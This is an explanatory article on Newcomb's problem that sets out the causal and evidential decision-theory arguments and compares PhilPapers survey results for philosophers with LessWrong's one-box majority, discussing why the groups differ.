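# Newcomb's problem: how professional philosophers and LessWrong readers answer it, and why they differ

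## Newcomb's problem and the arguments for one box and for two

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each choice will lead to. You are given two boxes. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and you keep the contents of what you take.

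The difficulty comes from how the closed box got its contents. Some time ago a Predictor, a being or machine with an excellent record of forecasting people's choices, forecast yours. It put the million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. You know all this, and you also know that the Predictor has since gone away and that nobody will touch the boxes before you choose.

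| | Predictor expected one box: closed box full | Predictor expected two boxes: closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Academic philosophers lean towards taking both boxes, while readers of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, mostly take one.

The physicist William Newcomb, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, came up with the puzzle in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party, through a mutual friend at Princeton, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which set off the academic debate. Spencer's review *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Nozick's report that when he tried the problem on friends and students, nearly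 everyone found the answer obvious, but they split "almost evenly" over what it was, and each half thought the other was being silly.

Martin Gardner brought the puzzle to a wider public in his *Scientific American* column of July 1973. So many readers wrote in that Gardner passed the letters to Nozick, whose comments fill most of the follow-up column of March 1974, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letters that tried to solve the puzzle, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two, so one-boxers made up 71% of those who chose a side. Another 13 correspondents thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four argued that such a Predictor could not exist, and five proposed some form of cheating. The letter writers were not a random sample, but the one-box answer clearly had a following outside philosophy from the start.

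### The conditions of the problem

Many quick solutions work by changing the problem, so the exact conditions matter. The statistician Radford Neal (2026) lists them at length in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The Predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future; it makes its prediction by examining you and perhaps your history. After it has filled the box or left it empty, you have plenty of time to think and are free to change your mind. You care only about the money from this one round, so you have no reason to build a reputation for a later game.

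Neal also requires that nothing you know about yourself change your estimate of the Predictor's accuracy. Suppose the Predictor is right about 99% of people in general but does badly with people who have studied decision theory, as you have. The 99% figure then doesn't apply to you, and neither does any calculation that uses it.

### The case for two boxes

Two-boxers argue that the million is either already in the closed box or it isn't, and nothing you do now can change that. If it is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 and taking only the closed box gets you $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 and taking only the closed box gets you nothing. Either way, you get $1,000 more by taking both.

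Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the argument for taking both boxes with an imaginary friend who has looked inside the closed box and wants you to end up with as much money as possible. Whether she saw a million or nothing, she would signal to you to take both boxes. You therefore know what a well-informed and well-meaning adviser would tell you, even if you don't have one.

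This is an argument from dominance, the principle that you should take an option if it does better than the alternative in every possible state of the world. The principle can fail when your choice affects which state occurs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she should not study. She overlooks that studying changes her chance of passing. Two-boxers agree that the principle must be restricted to exclude such cases, but say that it still applies to Newcomb's problem, since your choice has no influence on a box that the Predictor filled or left empty yesterday.

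Causal decision theory (CDT) turns this into a general rule: choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Robert Stalnaker sketched the idea in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. In the version that Lewis published in 1981, you list the hypotheses K about how the things you care about depend on what you do, and weight each by how likely you think it is:

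U(A) = Σ P(K) × value(A and K)

Only two hypotheses matter here. Either the closed box is full whatever you do, or it is empty whatever you do. Write q for your probability that it is full, and let value be measured in dollars:

U(one box) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0 = 1,000,000q

U(two boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

The difference is $1,000 for every value of q, so CDT recommends taking both boxes however accurate the Predictor is and however likely the million is. This recommendation requires only that you prefer more money to less, although the exact margin depends on valuing each extra dollar equally.

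### The case for one box

One-boxers argue from the Predictor's record. In the version LessWrong readers know best, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the Predictor is a superintelligence called Omega that has played the game 100 times and been right every time. Everyone who took only the closed box left with $1,000,000, and everyone who took both left with $1,000. You have no reason to think you are an exception, so you should expect the closed box to hold the million if you take it alone and to be empty if you take both.

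Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the general rule behind this reasoning: choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected value. Its formula weights each state S by how likely S is given that you perform the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × value(A and S)

Suppose the Predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. The probability that the opaque box is full is then 0.99 if you take only that box and 0.01 if you take both.

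V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

The gap is so large that EDT would still recommend one box if the Predictor were far less accurate. If r is the Predictor's accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of 1,000,000r, and two-boxing has an expected value of 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. The two are equal when 2,000,000r = 1,001,000, or r = 0.5005, so EDT recommends one box whenever the Predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Many of Gardner's correspondents did this calculation and saw no further problem.

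The threshold is low because the million is a thousand times the sure $1,000. Nozick pointed out that the threshold would move if you did not value each extra dollar equally. William Riker, a political scientist who wrote to Gardner, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers value money differently. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation. Such a difference ought to show in their choices among ordinary gambles, but Nozick replied that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem need not differ in those choices.

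Neal discusses an objection by the philosopher Isaac Levi, who pointed out in 1975 that a Predictor can have a high overall success rate without being any good at telling one-boxers from two-boxers. Suppose 99 people in 100 take both boxes. A Predictor that forecasts two boxes for everybody is right 99% of the time, but it leaves the closed box empty for the one-boxer too, so EDT recommends taking both. EDT recommends taking one box only if the closed box is full more often for one-boxers than for two-boxers, by more than 0.1 percentage points with these sums. The standard story easily meets that condition because its Predictor is reliable about each group separately.

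### Why the two calculations disagree

Both formulas multiply the same payoffs by their probabilities and add up the results. They differ only in the probability that the closed box is full. CDT uses a single probability, q, for both options, because your choice cannot change the contents. EDT uses one probability for one-boxing and another for two-boxing, because your choice is evidence about the contents.

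Suppose the Predictor is 99% accurate and, before deciding, you think there is a 90% chance that you will take both boxes. The probability that the closed box is full is then 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.8%. CDT uses 10.8% for both choices, which makes taking one box worth $108,000 and taking both worth $109,000. EDT uses 99% for taking one box and 1% for taking both, which gives $990,000 and $11,000. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, and both take account of the Predictor's accuracy, which CDT uses to get the 10.8%.

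Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the difference in statistical terms. EDT evaluates an act by the average payoff among people who in fact perform it, while CDT uses the average payoff if some outside intervention made people perform it. William Bamberger, an economist, made much the same point in a letter to Gardner, objecting that the one-boxer compares the average winnings of two groups of people, when the question is what one person would get from each option. Nozick thought this only restated the puzzle, because the dispute is about which probabilities a single person should use to work out her own prospects.

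The disagreement can also be described as one about when dominance reasoning is legitimate. Everyone agrees that the student with the exam went wrong because the states she considered were not independent of her acts. Schwarz's textbook points out that "independent" could mean either that the act does not cause the state or that it gives no evidence about the state. In the causal sense, the states in Newcomb's problem are independent of the choice, and dominance favours taking both boxes. They are not independent in the evidential sense, so if that is the sense that matters, the two-boxer is repeating the student's error. Relabelling the columns of the payoff table does not settle the matter. If the states are "the Predictor is right" and "the Predictor is wrong", taking both boxes pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, while taking one pays $1,000,000 or nothing, so neither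 option dominates.

Nozick argued for the causal reading with another case. A man knows that one of two men was his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines its carriers towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice cannot change who his father was. A defender of EDT can reply that the man's liking for scholarship is already evidence that he has the gene, so the choice adds little. But Nozick wrote that anyone who offers a clear parallel case must also explain why the original is less clear. He made the same demand of the one-boxers who told Gardner that the game was equivalent to one in which you move first, in the open.

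According to Nozick, the two-boxer fully expects to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is right. She believes that the Predictor foresaw her choice, that the closed box is therefore almost certainly empty, and that $1,000 is better than nothing. Many one-boxers who wrote to Gardner thought she was trying to outwit the Predictor, which Nozick considered too simple. She can hold her view even if the Predictor is infallible. One-boxers say that the choice is then simply between a million dollars and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the causal theorist's answer, that a person who takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both.

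Neal thinks taking two boxes is right in any version of the game that somebody could run today, but he makes an exception for a nearly perfect Predictor. He argues that such a Predictor would have to simulate your thoughts in detail. If a simulation of you would be conscious, you cannot tell whether you are the person or the simulation, and if you are the simulation, choosing one box causes the Predictor to fill it. CDT would then recommend one box. This argument depends on a contested view of consciousness, and Neal accepts that some people will think it breaks the rules of the problem.

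One-boxers may also have understood the problem correctly. Some of Gardner's correspondents suggested that a choice might affect the past, but EDT includes no such claim. A one-boxer can agree that the contents were settled yesterday and still hold that a good choice is one you should be glad to learn you are going to make. In his post, Yudkowsky sees no need to believe that his choice affects the box, since he can just take the closed box and find it full. He would judge a theory of rational choice by how much money its followers leave with.

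### Why LessWrong took up the puzzle

Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of his blog posts on human reasoning. The forum's guide for new users describes many of them as trying to ensure that the arrival of powerful AI goes well. To people with that concern, a predictable agent is not so far-fetched, since anyone with a copy of a program can run it in advance to see what it will do. Yudkowsky also argued in his 2008 post that even causal decision theorists would commit themselves to one box if they could do so before the Predictor's forecast, because the commitment would then cause the box to be full. An AI that can edit its own code can easily make such a commitment, so he expected a two-boxing AI that foresaw the problem to rewrite itself as a one-boxer. He wanted a general theory of what such an AI would turn itself into, and that search later led to functional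 decision theory (FDT).

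## What the surveys of philosophers and of LessWrong found

The PhilPapers Surveys of 2009 and 2020, named after an online index of philosophy, give better figures for professional philosophers than Nozick's straw poll of friends and students. David Bourget and David Chalmers explain how they ran the surveys in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). LessWrong has also surveyed its own readers, and in 2012 it asked them about Newcomb's problem.

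In both PhilPapers Surveys, more philosophers chose two boxes than one, but two-boxers were not a majority because many respondents gave some other answer. Specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes by a wide margin, while LessWrong's respondents favoured one box by about nine to one. The published percentages are easy to misread because some exclude people whom others include.

### How the PhilPapers Surveys worked

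In November 2009 Bourget and Chalmers invited 1,972 faculty members at 99 departments to answer 30 questions, and 931 (47%) took part, according to Sean Carroll's blog post *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013). Most of the departments were in English-speaking countries, and the rest were included for their strength in analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking departments. Other people could also take the survey, and PhilPapers counts 3,226 respondents in all, including 829 graduate students. The results usually quoted for "philosophers" cover only those 931 faculty members.

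At the same time as the 2009 survey, 727 people tried to predict its results. *What do philosophers believe?* (2014), the paper on the survey, concludes that philosophers have "quite inaccurate beliefs" about what their colleagues think, which is a good reason to rely on survey counts rather than impressions.

The 2020 survey ran from mid-October to mid-November and targeted a much wider group of 7,685 philosophers. Of these, 6,112 were regular faculty at departments with at least four members in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The other 1,573 worked elsewhere and had published in English. In total, 1,785 people (23%) completed the survey. The list had grown to 100 questions, but Newcomb's problem was one of the 40 that everybody received. Bourget and Chalmers also picked out 100 departments that resembled the ones from 2009, so that they could compare the two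 surveys. These departments had 2,407 philosophers, of whom 648 (27%) completed the survey.

Both surveys used the same wording: "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it, and the published results combine the two. They could also skip the question, say they didn't know it well enough, call themselves undecided, or reject the question in some other way. In 2020 it became easier to endorse both answers, but PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that only five or six people gave that or a similar response to this question.

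The wording leaves out the Predictor's accuracy and the sums of money, so respondents had to know the problem already. It is also slightly ambiguous, because people might be reporting which decision theory they think is correct rather than what they would do in front of the boxes. Carl Shulman, a LessWrong contributor, points this out in *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb’s problem*. Somebody who thinks CDT is probably right might still take one box because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

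### Philosophy faculty in 2009 and 2020

Of the 931 faculty members who took the 2009 survey, 292 chose two boxes and 198 chose one, according to PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*. The remaining 441, nearly half of the total, fell under "other", which included people who were undecided, skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

The main results from 2009 and 2020 are not directly comparable, because Bourget and Chalmers changed whom they counted. In 2009 they included people who skipped the question or called themselves insufficiently familiar with it. In 2020 they excluded the 714 such people among the 1,785 who completed the survey, leaving 1,071. Measured in these different ways, two-boxing rose from 31.4% to 39.0% and one-boxing from 21.3% to 31.2%.

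| Group and what the percentages are of | Two boxes | One box | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 faculty, all 931 | 31.4% | 21.3% | 47.4% |
| 2020 target group, the 1,071 familiar with the problem who answered | 39.0% | 31.2% | 30.2% |
| 2020 target group, all 1,785 | 23.4% | 18.7% | about 58% |
| 2020 comparable departments, all 648 | 31.2% | 20.1% | 48.7% |

With the 714 put back, the 2020 figures are lower than those of 2009. That isn't a real decline either, because the 2020 target group included many departments that the first survey had left out. The first and last rows of the table are the fair comparison, and they show almost no change over the eleven years.

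Bourget and Chalmers measure change by "swing", which PhilPeople defines as the change in how far an answer's percentage is above or below the average for all the answers to that question. Two-boxing was 5.05 points above the average of the two answers in 2009, and 5.55 points above it in the comparable departments in 2020. The swing towards two-boxing was therefore half a point, far too small to mean anything with 648 respondents.

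Among philosophers who answered both surveys, two-boxing fell from 35.0% to 33.5% and one-boxing from 23.1% to 21.7%, so there was almost no net shift towards either answer. Individuals may still have changed their minds, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

The wider target group was more evenly divided than the departments comparable to the 2009 sample. Of the people in those departments who gave an answer and knew the problem, 43% chose two boxes and 28% chose one, a lead of 15 points. In the target group as a whole, the lead was 8 points. The comparable departments should fall almost entirely within the target group, so we can estimate the answers of everyone else by subtraction. The remaining philosophers who chose a side were nearly evenly split, with roughly 216 two-boxers and 203 one-boxers.

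Many professional philosophers don't know Newcomb's problem well enough to take a side, although it is famous within decision theory. 714 respondents (40%) skipped the question or were unfamiliar with it, more than for any other of the 40 main questions. The next highest count was 662, for a question about rival theories of time. In the comparable departments, the share was about 27%.

### Whether the respondents were typical

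More than three quarters of the 2020 target group did not complete the survey, and those who did were not a random selection. Bourget and Chalmers could compare respondents with the whole group because they had a database covering nearly everyone they invited. Men were somewhat over-represented, and people working in metaphysics and epistemology were over-represented by about half. Historians of philosophy and specialists in non-analytic traditions were under-represented.

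They then gave more weight to groups that were underrepresented among the respondents. This lowered two-boxing from 23.4% to 21.2% of all respondents and one-boxing from 18.7% to 17.4%. Among those who chose a side, the share of two-boxers barely changed, from about 56% to 55%.

The correction covers only gender and area of work, though. Philosophers who enjoy puzzles like this may be more likely to fill in a long questionnaire, and no database records who enjoys them. The response rate also fell, from 47% in 2009 to 27% in the comparable departments in the later survey. Opinion could therefore have shifted while the results stayed stable, if a change in who responded offset the shift, although nothing suggests this happened.

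### Specialists in decision theory

The 2009 survey included 31 faculty members who listed decision theory as an area of specialization. Nineteen favoured two boxes, eight favoured one, and four gave another answer. Most of those who took a side were firm. In Shulman's breakdown, 13 accepted two boxes and six leaned that way, while seven accepted one box and one leaned towards it. He gives the ratio of two-boxers to one-boxers as 2.85 to 1, but his counts of 19 and 8 give about 2.4 to 1.

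In the larger target group of 2020, 48 specialists answered the question. According to Rob Bensinger's LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of them chose two boxes and 21% chose one. His table gives the gap as 58 points, but the correct figure is 52.

Bourget and Chalmers found that, among respondents who chose either one box or two, 22.7% of specialists were one-boxers, compared with 46.1% of non-specialists. Outside the philosophy of religion, where most specialists are theists and most other philosophers are not, this was one of the largest differences between specialists and non-specialists in the survey.

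These groups are small, so the margins of error are wide. Treating the respondents as a random sample gives a 95% margin of about 12 percentage points either way for the 2020 specialists and about 17 for the 2009 specialists. The 23-point gap between specialists and other philosophers in 2020 has a margin of about 13 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in who responded.

It is less clear whether specialists' answers changed over time. Bensinger thinks two-boxing became more popular with them between the surveys. In the comparable departments, it went from 19 of 31 specialists (61%) to about 16 of 22 (73%). But with so few people, the margin of error on that difference is around 25 points, so the data would also fit a small fall.

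### Other fields of philosophy

Bensinger, who favours taking one box and calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong", looked for a field of philosophy that agreed with him. He checked 26 other specialisms, mostly using responses from the comparable departments, and found two in which one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers.

The first was aesthetics, where 29% chose one box and 21% chose two. Only 14 aestheticians answered, so that was four people against three. The second was ancient Greek and Roman philosophy, where 17 people answered and 41% chose one box and 29% chose two, or seven against five. If one person in each field had switched from one box to two, aesthetics would have favoured two boxes and ancient philosophy would have been tied.

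At the other end of his list, philosophers of gender, race and sexuality chose two boxes by a margin of 31 points, but there were only 13 of them. The larger fields tell us more:

| Field (2020, comparable departments) | Number who answered | Two boxes | One box | Two-box lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of language | 100 | 47% | 25% | 22 points |
| Philosophy of mind | 96 | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
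| Epistemology | 129 | 47% | 32% | 15 points |
| Metaphysics | 123 | 44% | 32% | 12 points |
| Normative ethics | 102 | 42% | 32% | 10 points |

With about 100 people in a field, the margin of error on the lead is roughly 16 points. The leads in philosophy of language and philosophy of mind exceed their margins of error, but those in metaphysics and normative ethics do not. None of these five fields differs reliably from the others. Some philosophers are counted in more than one row because they can list several specialisms. The counts for all 26 fields add up to 1,188, although only 470 people in the comparable departments answered.

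Bensinger's table therefore can't support a ranking of fields. It shows a modest lead for two-boxing across most of philosophy, but no other field of comparable size comes close to decision theory, where specialists favoured two boxes by about 50 percentage points.

### LessWrong's own surveys

Shulman gives the counts from LessWrong's 2012 reader survey in a second post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* Of 1,183 respondents, 726 chose one box and 78 chose two. Another 53 were not sure, 86 said they didn't understand the problem, and 240 left the question blank. One-boxers were 61% of all respondents and 90% of those who chose a side.

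One-boxers made up 61% of all LessWrong respondents, so they would still have been a majority even if everyone who was unsure, confused or didn't answer had been a two-boxer. Neither side had such a majority among philosophy faculty, where two-boxers made up less than a third of all respondents even in 2009.

Shulman also ran a poll asking LessWrong readers how confident they were in one-boxing. A majority put their confidence at 99% or more, and 77% put it at 80% or more. He doesn't give the number of votes, and people who answer a poll about Newcomb's problem probably have stronger opinions than the average reader. Still, the result suggests that most one-boxers on the forum held their view firmly.

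The 2012 count is fourteen years old, and newer figures are scarce. The LessWrong post *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarizes a collection of polls by the researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein. Very large majorities chose one box in the two annual LessWrong surveys it includes, but the summary doesn't give their years or counts.

More recent surveys seem to have dropped the question. It does not appear in the forum's *2022 Survey Results*, which cover 186 people, or among the traditional census questions that the survey's organizer, Screwtape (2024), lists in *2023 Survey Results*, which had 558 respondents. Turnout has varied widely, peaking at 3,083 in 2016, so today's respondents may differ from those of 2012. The 90% figure describes an earlier readership, though the forum may well still favour one box as strongly.

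### The figures on a common footing

The simplest way to compare all these groups is to leave out everyone who didn't choose a side. This removes the problem of the changing denominator but hides how many people had no answer.

| Group | Number who chose a side | Two-boxers as a share of them | Rough margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 490 | 60% | ±4 points |
| Comparable departments, 2020 | about 330 | 61% | ±5 points |
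| Target group, 2020 | about 750 | 56% | ±4 points |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 27 | 70% | ±17 points |
| Decision theory specialists, 2020 | about 44 | 77% | ±12 points |
| LessWrong survey, 2012 | 804 | 10% | ±2 points |

Philosophers in general have no consensus on Newcomb's problem, though people on both sides sometimes speak of one. Two-boxers are ahead, but roughly four in ten of those with a view disagree, and many have no view. It is fair to say that a clear majority of specialists favor two boxes. "Consensus" seems too strong even there, since about one in five of the specialists surveyed in 2020 chose one box, and the estimate rests on a few dozen people.

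LessWrong's 90% comes closer to what the word normally means, but it describes people who saw a survey on a website and chose to fill it in. Philosophers volunteered too, but Bourget and Chalmers started from a list of names, so they knew how many people had declined and could check how respondents differed from the rest. LessWrong has no such list of its readers, and the margin of error in the table doesn't account for who chose to respond.

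Self-selection would have to be very strong to overturn the LessWrong result. One-boxers outnumbered two-boxers there by 9.3 to 1, so if readers were in fact evenly divided, one-boxers must have been more than nine times as likely as two-boxers to take the survey and answer the question. That is hard to believe, so the one-box majority is reliable even if the exact percentage is not. Much weaker self-selection could explain two-boxers' lead among philosophers in the 2020 target group, which could have been evenly divided if one-boxers were just 20% less likely than two-boxers to respond.

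## Why the two communities answer differently

Carl Shulman would take one box, but he saw most experts' disagreement with him as a reason to re-examine his view. In *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* (2013), he asked LessWrong's readers to explain the disagreement and suggested several explanations. Rob Bensinger took up the same question in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* (2021), using figures from the second PhilPapers Survey.

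They and their commenters proposed some explanations for why philosophers lean towards taking two boxes, and others for why LessWrong readers so strongly favour taking one. Whether philosophers or LessWrong readers are the unusual group depends on what everybody else chooses.

### What people outside both groups choose

Most polls of other people have leaned towards one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two new experiments and gathers three older results. It counts 483 one-boxers among 652 of Gardner's readers, or 74%, close to the 71% in the first batch of letters. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larsson put the problem to 19 people, and 17 took one box. In 1992 the psychologists Shafir and Tversky found 26 one-boxers among 40 participants, or 65%. In their version a computer program made the prediction from an existing database, so that participants would be less tempted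 to think their choice could affect the past.

Larger polls are closer to even. One-boxers led only narrowly in the Guardian's 2016 poll of its readers, and the largest samples in Oesterheld and Treutlein's collection of polls were the closest to an even split.

If about 65% of the public would one-box, LessWrong readers and philosophy faculty are equally far from the public. On LessWrong, 90% of those who chose a side one-boxed, which is 25 points above the public, while the faculty figure was 40% in 2009, 25 points below. The philosophers' answers then need explaining as much as LessWrong's do, and specialists in decision theory, at 23% in 2020, are further from the public than either group. If the public is instead evenly split, LessWrong is the outlier, at 40 points from the public, compared with 10 for faculty and 27 for specialists.

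### An experiment in which the majority switched

The two new experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* make it hard to say what the public thinks. Participants in both imagined being on a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine that has made two million predictions without a mistake has already predicted whether they will take the money. If it predicted that they would refuse, $1 million has gone into their bank account, which they can't check before the show. Refusing the $1,000 is equivalent to one-boxing, and taking it to two-boxing.

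| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment website | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
| People who took part | 343 | 320 |
| People left after exclusions | 99 | 92 |
| Explanation of how the machine predicts | None | It collects information about you before the show |
| Comprehension questions on the problem | Two, both about correct predictions | Four, including wrong predictions |
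| One-boxers | 84 (85%) | 31 (34%) |
| Two-boxers | 15 (15%) | 61 (66%) |

The experimenters had expected a one-box majority both times. They think people tend to unknowingly treat a very strong correlation as cause and effect, and so act as if refusing the $1,000 would put the million in the bank. Questions about wrong predictions make it obvious that the choice doesn't affect whether the million is there. The experimenters suspect these questions mattered more than the sentence about how the machine works, because Shafir and Tversky included similar information and still found a one-box majority.

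This is plausible, but three things changed between the experiments, including the website, so it is unclear which of them made the difference. Both experiments also excluded about 71% of their participants for failing attention checks, ignoring instructions or getting a comprehension question wrong, which left unusually careful readers. A comprehension question about what you would get if the machine were wrong also takes you through the steps of the dominance argument.

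One-boxing fell by 51 points between two groups of ordinary Americans who read almost the same story, and the gap between LessWrong readers and philosophy faculty is about 50 points. A difference in how people first meet the problem could therefore be enough to produce a gap of that size. Yudkowsky's version emphasizes Omega's perfect record and what past players won, while the standard argument for two-boxing goes through all four outcomes.

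The experiments also tested whether ordinary two-boxers think like causal decision theorists. Participants imagined having forgotten their choice and said which one they would prefer to learn they had made. The philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, holds that a two-boxer should hope to learn that she took one box, since that would mean she is almost certainly rich. But nine of the 15 two-boxers in the first experiment and 56 of the 61 in the second preferred to learn that they had taken both boxes. The distinction between a good choice and good news is central to the academic case for two-boxing, and people seem to learn it from philosophy.

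There was also no clear link between people's answers and future bias, the preference for having pleasures ahead of you and pains behind you. A link seemed possible because two-boxers treat the contents of the box as over and done with, so they might care less about the past in general. In the second experiment, 38% of two-boxers and 42% of one-boxers were future-biased. This difference and the small one in the first experiment were both well within chance.

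### Training and selection in philosophy

Philosophy undergraduates answer more like the public than their teachers do. Shulman found that 40 of the 217 undergraduates in the 2009 PhilPapers Survey chose one box and 35 chose two. The remaining 142 gave another answer, mostly because they didn't know the problem well enough. Among those who chose a side, one-boxers made up 53% of undergraduates, 40% of faculty and 30% of specialists.

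The difference between undergraduates and faculty is 13 points, with a margin of error of about 12, so it is only just larger than chance would easily produce. If the difference is real, studying philosophy may persuade people to take two boxes, or people who already favour two boxes may be more likely to become philosophers. The survey results fit both explanations because they compare different people at each stage and don't track the same people over time.

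In an earlier LessWrong discussion, Shulman compared graduate students with faculty in the same specialism to see whether a field attracts people who already hold a view or leads them to adopt it. In the philosophy of religion, faculty were less likely than graduate students to believe in God, which suggests that the field attracts believers rather than creating them. In decision theory, only nine graduate students answered. Three chose two boxes and two chose one, but the sample is too small to support a conclusion.

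Training may matter more in decision theory, because few people have heard of Newcomb's problem before they meet it in a class or an article, whereas many have religious convictions long before they study religion. Shulman replied that people have strong and differing intuitions as soon as they hear the problem, though he also thought that learning about dominance arguments "really does sway people". If it does, it probably does so early, since faculty who answered both PhilPapers Surveys showed almost no net movement in eleven years.

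Bourget and Chalmers write that their data do not show whether views influence what people specialize in, specialization influences views, or both. The specialists' two-box majority is some evidence for two-boxing if they came to it by studying the arguments, but much weaker evidence if the field mainly recruits people who already agreed.

### Distance from analytic philosophy

In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, Bensinger offers a broader version of the training explanation. He suggests that aestheticians, historians of philosophy, philosophers of religion and applied ethicists have had less exposure to the culture of analytic philosophy, so their answers stay closer to the general public's. This would also explain why two-boxers led by less in the wide target group than in the 2009-comparable departments, which have a higher proportion of analytic philosophers.

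Other survey results suggest the same. Among the 2009 answers, Bourget and Chalmers found seven sets that tended to go together, and two-boxing belonged to the only set with a clear link to analytic philosophy. That link was weak, with a correlation of 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match. In 2020, supporters of virtue ethics, which starts from good character and goes back to Aristotle, chose one box by 112 to 100, while the target group as a whole leaned towards two.

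Bensinger points out that philosophers of gender, race and sexuality don't fit his idea. He would have expected them to resemble the public too, but they leaned strongly towards two boxes. That group was tiny, so this is weak evidence against him, but the fields that support him are nearly as small. Fields such as the philosophy of mathematics and cognitive science are firmly analytic but close to evenly divided, which he explains separately. He thinks people there are good enough to see through bad arguments for two boxes. Together, the two explanations could fit almost any pattern across fields. Bensinger calls both explanations low-confidence guesses made after seeing the results.

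Belief in God is another possible sign of distance from the analytic mainstream. Shulman reports that in 2009 most theists with a view chose one box and most atheists chose two. Among the 655 people who answered both questions, the correlation between atheism and two-boxing was 0.125, which is unlikely to be chance but accounts for less than 2% of the variation in answers. Commenters suggested that theists find it easier to accept a being that knows what they will do, or that some atheists take both boxes to deny that anything could have such godlike powers.

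Neither suggestion helps to explain LessWrong readers' answers. Atheism and physicalism, the view that everything is physical, are popular among them, and both were associated with two-boxing among the philosophers surveyed. If LessWrong readers followed the same pattern, these views would make them slightly more likely to take both boxes.

### Arguments and self-selection on LessWrong

According to Shulman, almost every LessWrong post about decision theory argued for one-boxing or assumed it. He thought opinion there might shift if academic decision theorists came and argued for two-boxing, or if there were less social pressure to favour one-boxing. He also thought that graduate students who read the computer science literature on programs that can inspect each other's code would probably move towards one-boxing. But he doubted that reading it would turn a majority of almost three to one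 for two-boxing into nine to one for one-boxing.

A commenter on his post suggested four possible reasons the forum is so one-sided. Readers may have met stronger arguments for one-boxing than most philosophers have, the forum may attract and keep people who already agreed, readers may be copying Yudkowsky because of his standing, or one-boxing may simply be correct. Another commenter replied that the last explanation works only if LessWrong readers are also better than decision theorists at spotting the correct answer, and compared the forum to a university department that fills up with supporters of its most famous professor's theory.

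Individual readers' accounts support both persuasion and self-selection as explanations. One commenter had thought two-boxing was obviously right and changed sides only after reading LessWrong. Another first heard of the problem elsewhere, found one-boxing obvious from the start, and thought the forum attracted people with the same instincts.

If new readers arrive with the 65% one-box share that Shafir and Tversky found, persuasion alone would have to convert nearly three-quarters of the forum's two-boxers to bring that share to 90%. Selection alone would require one-boxers to be about five times as likely as two-boxers to join and stay. Both requirements are demanding, so a mixture of the two effects seems more likely, but a single survey from 2012 can't show how much each contributed.

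Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A commenter proposed putting the problem to people who resemble LessWrong readers but have never seen it discussed there. If nine in ten of them chose one box, persuasion would explain little of the one-box majority on LessWrong. Some polls in Oesterheld and Treutlein's collection sampled similar groups and also found large one-box majorities, but people in those groups may well have picked up the idea from LessWrong.

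### Choosing an act or choosing an agent

Perhaps the two communities are answering different questions. A philosopher may take "one box or two boxes?" to ask which act is rational once the Predictor has made its prediction. A reader interested in AI may take it to ask what kind of agent you would build if you knew it would face the problem. People on both sides can agree that the agent should be a one-boxer, because its design affects the prediction.

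Shulman thought that thinking about which decision procedures it is rational to program could shift people's intuitions towards one-boxing. This seems to have happened to one of his commenters, who had seen the problem as a contrived trick to punish CDT until they started thinking about AIs that could simulate a person accurately. Another commenter pointed out that some two-boxers distinguish ideally rational behaviour from the behaviour that pays best.

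Some philosophers think the problem is an unfair test, since anyone can invent a game that rewards people for following one theory and punishes them for following another. A commenter replied that a game is unfair only if it pays people according to how they reach their decision. In Newcomb's problem, only your choice matters. Someone who takes one box because it comes first in the alphabet gets the same million as someone who takes it after careful calculation.

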